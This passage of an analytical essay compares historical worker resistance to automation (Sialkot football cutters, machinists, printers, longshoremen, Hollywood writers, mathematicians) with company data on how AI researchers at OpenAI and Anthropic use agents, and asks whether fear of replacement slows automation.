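The mixed results on adoption probably hide some real resistance. Unions can also speed up a change by negotiating who gains from it, but nobody did this in Sialkot. Of the 18 owners there who explained why they hadn't tied pay to the new die, six said workers would come to expect more such incentives. The cutters mostly felt it was not their place to suggest changes to how they were paid. A union official would not have hesitated to suggest them, and $12 a month would have been easy to agree on.

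### Hidden use of AI at work

Office workers have another reason to avoid AI, or at least to avoid being seen using it. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four experiments with more than 4,400 people. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and participants did judge AI users that way. In a simulated hiring task, managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose candidates who used it regularly, but managers who frequently used it preferred those candidates.

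This makes the penalty a poor reason to expect delay at a frontier AI company, where nearly every manager uses AI and a researcher who avoided it would look odd. Colleagues may still respect a researcher less for letting an agent choose the research question than for letting it write the code.

A penalty can also lead people to use AI in secret. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Secret use speeds up the work, but, as in Mathewson's factories, the employer doesn't learn that the work can be done faster. A company that counted only official use would underestimate how quickly its employees were adopting AI.

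In a 2025 survey for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, 31 percent of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. But the survey's description of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, so it could cover someone who stopped using a chatbot because it didn't help. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people deliberately damage anything, or of whether their employers lost any time.

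### Refusing to train a replacement

Withholding know-how is a more serious possibility, because AI systems can learn from records of how people work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment by the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li with 971 people on an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that did not mention this. The economists then offered each person $10 for the right to use their past survey data. People who had learned about AI training were more likely to refuse (41 percent, compared with 25 percent of the others) and less willing to do future surveys at their usual pay.

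So the information led about one person in six to turn down money they would otherwise have taken. Most people still sold their old survey answers, which are far less valuable than knowing how to rescue a training run. Some may have refused because they dislike AI companies or care about privacy, rather than because they feared being replaced. AI researchers also already know what their records could be used for, without watching a video. If this knowledge makes people withhold their records, we would expect AI researchers to be doing so already.

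Workers told the same economists that they had a good deal of control over how much of their knowledge their employer could see. They could write less down, or talk where the company did not monitor them. An AI researcher could explain a tricky fault to a colleague over lunch instead of in the team's chat channel, where an agent might later read it.

The economists' model also shows why withholding knowledge tends to fail when people do it individually. Suppose two engineers know how to rescue the same kind of failing run, and the company would pay up to $1 million to teach an agent to do it. Once one engineer sells that knowledge, the other's is worth almost nothing. Each has reason to sell first, and the company can use this competition to push the price far below $1 million. If they bargained together, the company would have to deal with both at once. In the model, collective ownership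 of work data protects workers better than individual ownership, which the people in the survey preferred. Collective ownership also gives workers less reason to hide what they know, so stronger bargaining power for staff could speed up automation.

### When resistance causes a delay

The Sialkot cutters could delay adoption of the new die because they lost money by using it, the owners relied on them to judge it, and no other firm's success with it changed the owners' minds. Each of these conditions holds only partly at an AI company.

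Researchers lose little from using agents day to day, because they earn salaries, like the cutters at the firm that bought 32 dies, and many own shares. They might still resist a tool that saves the company money but takes more of their time. Suppose an agent could plan experiments that needed a fifth less computing power, but only if the researcher wrote much longer instructions. Researchers might then call the agent unreliable because of the extra work, even if they weren't worried about their future employment. A manager could probably solve the problem by allowing them more time.

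The possible loss of a job is a much bigger obstacle, though employers could perhaps afford to compensate for it. The $150 bonus in Sialkot was about what a cutter stood to lose in a year. The equivalent for a researcher whose next job would pay $600,000 less a year is a $600,000 bonus, and OpenAI has given some of its staff larger one-off bonuses than that. But it would be harder to know whom to pay, because a research manager would have to identify which employee was hiding something worth $600,000, whereas the Sialkot owner knew exactly what he wanted his cutter to demonstrate.

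AI managers are better judges of their tools than the owners of the football factories were. Many are researchers who use the same agents, and a manager who doubted a claim about one could give it the same task that afternoon. But some owners still believed their cutters after the economists had demonstrated the die in front of them, even though an owner could settle the matter by counting pentagons for three minutes. A manager who wants to know whether an agent can run a whole study of sparse attention may have to wait weeks for the result, and if the agent fails, the cause could be a reluctant researcher's instructions.

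Competition does not always expose resistance quickly. By spring 2013, the big firm in Sialkot was using the new die for about half of its production, and most of the firms given a free die were still not using it. But the die's 1 percent saving was easy to ignore, and AI companies expect far more from automation. They also publish what their agents achieve and hire one another's staff. Atkin and colleagues also suspect that firms used to stable technology adapt less easily, and no AI company is in that position.

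Staff could conceal what an agent can do only until the company learned of it some other way. Suppose a manager would discover it after a year, a rival would publish a similar result after six months, and a new colleague would bring the method from another company after four months. The secret then delays the company by four months, plus the time it takes to put the method to use. A method that works only with one team's software could stay hidden much longer, since neither a rival nor a new colleague would reveal it.

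## How skilled workers have shaped automation they could not stop

Workers who can delay a technology for only a few months may still influence who operates it, what it does and who gains from it. They have done best when their employer needed something from them and had not yet settled these questions. American machinists had little influence over the decision that mattered most to them.

### Recording a machinist's movements

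After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to make machine tools such as lathes cut metal automatically. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, an engineer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers, so making the tape didn't require a machinist.

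In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that numerical control beat equally promising ways of automating machine tools partly because the alternatives left control of production with skilled workers. He did not think it won because it was technically or economically superior. It was developed in a laboratory at MIT, and the US Air Force created the market for it. One alternative was record-playback, developed by General Electric, which had the largest strike in its history in 1946. According to lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, managers saw it as a defect that a machinist had to make the recording.

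Competition was weak here because the military was paying. It spent $62 million on development alone, and the machines were too expensive for small firms. So the usual economic objection to an argument like Noble's, that a firm which rejects a cheaper method to weaken its workers will lose business to one that adopts it, has less force here. A better objection is that numerical control could cut complicated curves, such as those of aircraft parts, that a machinist could hardly produce by hand. A specialist in the technology also wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument "just does not work" for the industry he had chosen.

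Manufacturers eventually brought back a digital form of record-playback because numerical control was inefficient. This supports Noble's view that the early choice of numerical control was wasteful. It also suggests that cost does eventually determine which technology manufacturers use, although the machinists had to wait decades for the change.

AI researchers are in a better position than the machinists because they work in the laboratories that develop the technology. However, recording their work would not protect them the way record-playback might have protected machinists. A tape could only repeat a part that somebody had already made, so each new part needed a machinist, but a model trained on recordings of researchers may learn to do experiments that nobody recorded.

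### Printers and the typesetting machine

Printers did much better. They had set each letter by hand before newspapers began using the Linotype in 1886, which let one person at a keyboard cast a whole line of type in hot metal. The printers' union accepted the machine but insisted that its own members operate it at union rates, and members of its New York branch, known as Big Six, were the first to use one, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. The union had this power because a newspaper can't sell yesterday's edition, so a strike costs it money from the first day. The union controlled typesetting for most of a century.

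Computers were a bigger threat because they could replace typesetters altogether. The New York Times first aimed to switch to them in 1964. But the city's papers had recently been through a 114-day strike, and in 1965 they bargained away their right to new forms of automation. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the union asked the New York Post for half of the wages a typesetting computer would save in return for its consent, and that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the computer.

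The publishers could not wait for the contract to expire, either. The court in *New York News, Inc. v. New York Typographical Union No. 6* quoted a clause that kept the old conditions in force afterwards until the two sides agreed on new ones or one of them authorised some other action. Three of the city's papers had identical contracts, so none of them could easily gain an advantage over the others.

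In 1974 the printers voted by 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate fully, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. In return they got jobs for life. The Washington Post, with about 1,000 printers on its payroll, agreed to a similar guarantee that year, according to the American Postal Workers Union (2003). Big Six, the New York printers' union, had delayed computers for about ten years after the Times first wanted them. It then accepted the end of the craft to protect existing printers, but won nothing for people who had hoped to join the trade.

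Printers who refused to use a new machine fared worse. When a newspaper called the Tribune brought in faster typesetting machines, its Linotype operators refused to switch. The paper then insisted on a contract clause that let it hire trainees off the street. One of those trainees tells the story in Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU*. The department running the new machines grew, and the Linotypes slowly disappeared. A researcher who refuses to work with agents could likewise leave decisions about those agents to whoever the company hires next.

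### Longshoremen who sold their rules

Before shipping containers, gangs of longshoremen moved cargo on and off ships in slings. On the US West Coast, their union had won rules that limited the weight of each load, fixed the size of each gang and required the men to handle some cargo more than once. Employers badly wanted to end these rules because a ship earns nothing in port.

In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers buy out the restrictions. A first fund of $1.5 million followed in 1959. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) then removed most of the restrictions. Employers could now change their methods and use labour-saving machines if they followed the safety rules. In exchange, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, they paid for benefits that protected the men's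 jobs and income.

The two sides added new provisions in 1966, but in 1971 the longshoremen struck along the whole coast, partly over who would pack the containers. Later contracts also allowed automation, according to a letter from the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents the employers, but a dispute over automation was delaying a new contract in 2023. The original bargain therefore held for about ten years, and the two sides have had to renegotiate it for each new kind of machine.

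Air Freight News credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports grow in the 1960s, while East and Gulf Coast ports, where union members resisted automation, did not gain in the same way. This is weak evidence that resistance held those ports back, because trade from Asia was booming and most of it would have arrived on the West Coast anyway.

The longshoremen could get money for giving up their rules only because the rules slowed the work. AI researchers have hardly any formal rights of this kind. A habit of reviewing agents' code gives them less bargaining power than a contract that requires review, because a manager can end the habit without asking anyone.

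### Writers who removed the saving

Hollywood's writers won such a contract in September 2023, after a 148-day strike. Studios can still use AI, as Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports, but the contract makes it harder for them to save money by paying writers less.

Suppose an original script costs a studio $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the contract, the studio could generate a first draft with AI, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $60,000. Under the contract, AI output does not count as literary material, so the studio has to treat the person it hires as the script's first writer. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the writers' union, a studio also has to tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. The studio can't require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees.

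These terms ran until May 2026, and the next contract kept all of them. It also requires companies to notify the union in writing when they license scripts for training a commercial AI system, but writers cannot veto the license. The union also tells members to refuse if a studio asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, since a transcript amounts to free written work. Refusing is another way of withholding know-how, but the writers do it openly and with their union's support.

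AI researchers might ask for something comparable, such as a rule that someone who directs an agent's experiment gets the same credit and bonus as someone who runs an experiment by hand. The company would still gain from faster research, and researchers would lose less by showing what an agent could do, so the rule might well speed up automation.

### Mathematicians and computer scientists in 2026

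The closest comparison is with mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, who in 2026 had to decide what to do about AI that could carry out much of their research.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Terence Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but objected that AI companies treat the solution as the goal, when mathematicians want the understanding that usually comes with it. In the past, solving a famous problem took new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that a rush of announcements would cut this process short and leave earlier work uncredited. They also worried about students, who learn by working on problems that suit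 them, but they proposed no rules to address any of these concerns.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well", because mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, as when they began accepting computer-assisted proofs. András Juhász of Oxford admitted to fearing for his own job, but wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that colleagues often conflate this fear with the purpose of research. AI researchers who defend human control over their work could be making the same mistake, which would be hard for them or anyone else to detect.

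The mathematicians had already published a more practical document in June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They asked authors to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for whatever the AI produced and credit only humans. They wanted mathematicians, not technology companies, to choose which questions matter, and suggested that these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, but neither the Union nor the drafters can enforce it.

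STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, can refuse papers, and it set rules for 2027. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. But STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors could not answer questions at the conference. So each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

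None of this seems to have reduced the use of AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics in the week after the medallists' declaration. Authors disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself in 35 percent of the papers and stated that they had not used it at all in only 4 percent. Another 56 percent had no statement, so the true share that used AI for the mathematics could have been anywhere from 35 to 91 percent. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Some of the increase may be due to greater honesty, which the Leiden drafters and De Bie had both asked for.

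STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new policies. It received 1,665. The rules may have kept the number from rising further. They make authors spend time learning to explain what AI helped them write, but were never meant to stop them from using it.

Protest had a clearer effect on one event, the Caltech Mathathon. Students planned for 100 teams to use AI to attack open problems, and Anthropic agreed to give them $1 million in computing credits. Thousands of people signed a letter asking the students to suspend the event. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that after Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, the students decided that the teams would look for new proofs of old results instead. The teams would still have 40 hours, but some would then spend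 two months revising and writing up their work with mentors. The critics mostly changed what the teams would work on, and slowed only the final stage, when people had to understand the results.

### What AI researchers could keep for themselves

Mathematicians want to keep choosing the problems, setting the standard for a good result and making the final check. AI researchers could try to keep the same roles. This would slow research when work has to wait for a person, but would only redirect it when the agents can work on something else at full speed.

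Choosing research problems takes little time but can have a large effect on what an AI company learns. Planning is still a small part of what agents do at these companies, so for now people mostly make this choice. A researcher who spends a morning choosing a week's work for agents delays them by half a day at most, and not at all if they are still busy with the previous problem. If the researcher has them investigate why a model misleads its users, instead of how to train the next model more cheaply, the company does just as much research but may take longer to build a more capable system.

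Writing the tests that define success may even speed up automation. Agents work best with a clear target, and Claude agents beat the human researchers in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where people had written the scoring rules. Alper and colleagues point out that AI developers like mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, which provides almost unlimited feedback for training. Researchers who turn their judgement into an automatic test decide what the agents aim for, but they also give the company a way to train agents without consulting the researchers again.

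A stricter test could slow the work, because testing a new method on models of three sizes instead of one takes more computing power. The extra trials might also save time by exposing a method that works only on small models before the company spends months on it.

Final review is the control most likely to cause a long delay. Suppose a team's agents finish 40 experiments a week and its researchers can properly review 60. Insisting on human review then delays the work very little. If better agents finish 240 a week, the researchers can review only a quarter of them, and making the agents faster still only lengthens the queue. The team would lose less than three-quarters of its progress, because people could review the most promising results first. But they would need a quick way to find those results, probably another agent, which would then be doing part of the review.

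Researchers could also favour the automation of safety work. Suppose a team is limited by computing power and moves a fifth of its chips from training methods to automated tests for deception. A training project that would have taken ten weeks now takes twelve and a half, although the agents are doing as much research as before. This delay may not last. If progress comes to depend on trust in monitoring, as Pachocki expects, better safety tests could let OpenAI run its agents with less supervision and go faster later. That result should please someone who fears badly monitored AI, but it might not please someone who wanted governments to have more time.

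Managers have little reason to take away a control that does them no harm, so researchers will probably keep choosing which problems to work on for as long as they do it better than agents. They will find it harder to keep reviewing agents' work if the reviews delay hundreds of experiments, unless a contract or a law requires them. Few AI researchers have a union to negotiate such a contract, and the demands of the union at Google DeepMind in London are mainly about military uses of AI. If researchers did win a binding right to review agents' work, their employer could offer to pay them to give it up, as the shipping companies did with the longshoremen's rules.

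## What the AI companies' own records show

If many AI researchers were avoiding agents, their employers' records should show it, because companies log how long agents run and what they cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal of this information since June 2026. The published information makes it hard to believe that many of their researchers refuse to use agents, but it is much less useful for finding a researcher who runs agents all day and conceals the most valuable thing the agents can do.

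### Time and money spent on agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so each human workday came with 24.8 agent-hours, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

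Running time doesn't measure results, since an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a serious bug. The total also includes subagents, which an agent starts to help it, so one instruction from a researcher can add the running time of many agents. By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) takes this figure from a second OpenAI report, published on 18 November.

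An average can hide people who hardly use agents, but OpenAI also gives figures for the median researcher. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If nine people used $600 each and one used $7,000, that one person would account for 56 percent of the total.

These are OpenAI's list prices, so a more expensive model raises the figure even if nobody does more with it. A clumsy user may also spend more than a skilful one to get the same answer. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

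But prices cannot explain most of the growth. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. The research department's median use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, the largest rise of any department. The legal department's was 13 times higher. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues behind those figures, describes use of the company's coding agent, Codex, as "nearly universal" inside OpenAI.

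Outright refusal to use agents must therefore be rare there. Researchers' use of agents grew faster than lawyers' use, though you might expect the opposite if fear of replacement kept people away from them. But agents suit researchers' work better, so the faster growth doesn't prove that researchers are unafraid.

### What researchers give the agents to do

OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for technical help less often. Daily posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where they seek it, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer people attend, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff attribute the change to AI agents, which they say are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal systems.

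Agents can repair the company's private software either because staff have written down enough about it or because the agents can work it out from the code. In both cases, withholding knowledge protects a researcher less than it used to. The number of posts could also have fallen because staff started asking their questions at lunch, where agents couldn't read the answers, but then people with questions would probably still have come to office hours. The number of posts doesn't measure whether the agents' answers were any good.

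High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of the tokens that agents produce, even though the use of agents for every kind of research work grew between January and August. Token counts can understate the importance of planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. An agent's one-page plan could determine a month of work but add very few tokens. The share would be low if researchers were keeping the choice of problems for themselves, but also if agents were bad at choosing them.

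People also stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure counts interventions whether or not the agent would have succeeded without help.

OpenAI's November report has a more demanding measure, the share of all delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. From March to October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so the rise may be partly due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

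Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate makes reluctance hard to detect, because the figures leave out tasks that nobody delegates. Suppose agents could do 60 of a team's 100 tasks, but the researchers hand over only the 30 that threaten them least. If the agents complete 27 of those, the records show a 90 percent success rate and omit the other 30 tasks the agents could have done.

Agents' success also varies greatly with the kind of work. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An engineer who writes inference software may therefore have good reason to use agents far less than a colleague who monitors training runs.

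### Code written by Claude

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In October 2026, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude had written over 90 percent of code contributions in September.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90 percent or more before June, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. Neither percentage reflects who decided what the code should do. Code counts as written by AI even if an engineer specified every function and rejected nine earlier drafts.

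The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that this rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. For the third quarter, Infobae puts the figure at more than 45 times.

Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, agents that took over the coding let a researcher finish five projects in the time one used to take. If each project needed as much code as before, the amount of code would rise fivefold. A larger rise means that people are also producing code they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the total amount of code only up to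 a limit.

Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But the company would not have done this work without Claude, so it did not save four years of work.

People also have to check what the agents write, and Anthropic found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests software. Activity rose 59 percent, but the median team added 7 percent less to the main version of its software.

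A reviewer who insisted on reading everything could therefore cause a real delay. Anthropic has responded by automating part of this work with a Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Researchers who rely on review to slow automation may find that an agent does more and more of the reviewing.

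### How much faster people think they are

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown figure is out of date, but the experiment still shows that skilled people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work.

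METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 and had abandoned the study's design by February 2026. Measuring the effect of AI requires people to do some tasks without it, and many developers were unwilling to do that. Some refused to take part unless they could use AI for everything. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI.

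This biased the results against finding a benefit from AI. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five tasks and makes no difference to another five. If the developer submits only the second five, the experiment finds no benefit. METR estimated that developers who returned from the first experiment were now 18 percent faster with AI, though the true effect could have been anything from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. It estimated that new recruits were 4 percent faster. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger.

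The developers would rather drop out of a study than give up the tool, which is the opposite of resisting its adoption. But nobody had asked them to hand over their whole job, and most were probably not building the systems that might replace them.

In a May 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own research staff, who presumably knew best how easy it is to overestimate such gains, reported the smallest of any group.

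Anthropic's researchers gave a higher number when the company polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with it as they would without AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. That wording excludes the extra projects that inflate the code figures. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

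The fact that researchers gave this estimate to their employer is evidence against the view that they hide what agents can do, and it matters more here than the estimate's size. Someone afraid of higher targets would be expected to say that AI makes little difference. OpenAI's staff were just as forthcoming. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In a team of ten, that means telling the company that the agents are worth more than four colleagues. People trying to keep the agents' value secret would be unlikely to answer like this, although respondents may have assumed that they would be among the six who stayed, and someone who admits to a fourfold gain could still be hiding an eightfold one.

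### How much faster the research has become

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that the work was at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, with a person still supervising. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

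IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time.

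So Claude was rating its own contribution, although the people who chose the method had some reason to be careful with it. The index can also jump when the work changes only a little. If Claude's part in a task grows from 45 percent to 55 percent, the task might move from collaboration to AI leadership. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, including over 60 percent in which Claude did a substantial part while a person still led. Any tasks that people kept leading because they were reluctant to give up control would be in that 60 percent, along with the tasks that agents could not yet lead.

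None of these figures measures whether the models are improving faster. METR (2026) investigated that question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index of many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

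METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is far below the eightfold rise in code and well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. The estimate is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because scores on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to research with vaguer goals.

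Anthropic's own public estimate was more cautious. In August it said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called exceeding that plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. A company that sells AI has a reason to round such a number up to two, but it also has a reason to describe it as less than two if it wants to avoid alarming the public.

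A doubled pace is consistent with researchers automating their work willingly, but it might have tripled if they had been more willing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Widespread refusal to use agents would probably have counted as a bottleneck, but fifteen interviews are much less likely to reveal a few specialists who each keep something back.

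### Why some researchers use ten times as much AI

OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, while one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. Of all the figures, this gap looks most like evidence of reluctance. If one researcher in ten can find a use for that much AI, perhaps the others could too and are choosing not to.

But similar gaps also appear where staff are not building their own replacements. AI Native Landscape's *The 6x Gap* summarises OpenAI's 2025 data on about 9,000 workers at around 100 companies. The heaviest users sent six times as many messages as the median employee in the same companies with the same tools. They differed mainly in how many kinds of task they used AI for. A sixfold gap can evidently arise without a frontier researcher's fears, so reluctance would have to explain, at most, why the gap at OpenAI is larger. Even that comparison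 is rough, because spending can vary more than message counts when one long task costs far more than one short question.

Different tasks could explain much of the rest. A manager who spends the day in meetings and an engineer who runs twenty experiments at once both count as researchers in OpenAI's figures. The engineer could easily use ten times as much AI as the manager without being any keener on automation.

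Knowledge of the field probably explains less. Anthropic found only a modest gap in success with its coding agent between experts and people with intermediate knowledge, and nearly everyone who does research at OpenAI should have at least intermediate knowledge. But managing a dozen agents at once is a different skill, and some excellent researchers may be bad at it.

OpenAI does not cap its employees' use of its tools, according to SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI. But agents that design experiments need chips to run those experiments, so a researcher whose team has used up its share of chips has little reason to start more agents, however many tokens the company allows. OpenAI notes that its researchers' record number of experiments coincided with large increases in both computing power and the use of agents.

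### How to tell reluctance from the other explanations

The four explanations are hard to separate in a single month's figures. They predict different things when something changes:

| Why someone uses little AI | After a better model arrives | After the company guarantees their job |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to be replaced | They use it more for routine work, but not for the work that keeps them employed | They soon give agents more of that work, using the same model |
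| Unsuitable tasks | They use it more once it can do their tasks | Little changes |
| Lack of skill | They catch up slowly as they learn | Little changes without training |
| Limited computing power | Little changes unless they get more | Little changes |

The median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use was around $150 to $165 in early July 2026 and climbed to about $600 by late August. Staff seem to have gained access to a better model, which Willison (2026) guessed was the one later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, many people had apparently been using little AI because the earlier models were not good enough for their tasks. A lack of skill would be a poor explanation, since few people become four times as skilled in a month.

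By October the median had reached $2,400, about a third of what a researcher at the 90th percentile had used in August. Heavy users had also increased their use, and some were using up to $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reports. Reluctant researchers would be unlikely to quadruple their use twice in four months.

This natural experiment has flaws. The newer model may have cost more per token, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, which may have changed what people were working on. The totals also don't show which tasks people handed over. A researcher who gave the new model four times as much coding but never let it choose an experiment would appear eager to automate research.

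A change in rewards would be a better test, as it was for the football factories in Sialkot. An AI company could pick half of its research teams at random and guarantee their members' jobs and unvested shares for three years. It would give both halves the same models and computing power. After three months, it would compare how much of each team's work agents could do without help, including choosing what to test next. If agents could do much more of the work in the teams with guarantees, researchers' fear for their jobs had probably been slowing automation.

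Researchers who hold back for safety probably won't respond to this guarantee, because they aren't trying to protect their jobs. They might respond to better monitoring of agents, or to proof that rival companies had slowed down too. A company could therefore learn something about motives by changing one of these at a time, but it would need many more teams than there were firms in the Sialkot experiment to get a clear answer.

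A company could start with an easier test by taking a task that a light user says agents cannot do, such as running a full study of sparse attention, and giving it to a heavy user from another team. If the heavy user's agents also fail, the task was too hard for them. If they succeed, the company could show the light user how they did it. A light user who had lacked only the skill should then be able to repeat the result. If they still report failure with the same instructions, model and chips, they may not want the agents to succeed.

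### When managers count AI use

Whichever test a company chooses, it should not judge the result by how much people use AI. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) cites an engineering manager at Meta who said that managers there now consider each engineer's token use in performance reviews. High use is not a good sign by itself, but an engineer who seems to achieve little and uses few tokens looks like an obvious low performer, while heavy use by a high performer counts as a sign of commitment to AI. Uber, which does not build frontier models, found that its "power users", who work with agents on at least 20 days a month, submit more code.

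When a company counts tokens, its engineers have a reason to use agents whether or not the agents help. They have a stronger reason if they fear for their jobs, and in March 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to cut up to a fifth of its staff. So the fear that might lead people to hide what agents can do may also lead them to spend a lot on agents. The bank wiring men at Hawthorne had to report steady output to avoid attention, whereas a researcher at a company that counts tokens can avoid it by having agents repeat finished experiments every night.

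Anthropic says it does not reward people for how many lines of code they write, which makes its code figures easier to trust. But staff at any AI company know that their managers hope to see the product used. These incentives should least distort results that a researcher cannot produce by leaving an agent running, such as an experiment that a second team can repeat or a fault that stays fixed.

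## Can employees hold back together, and for how long?

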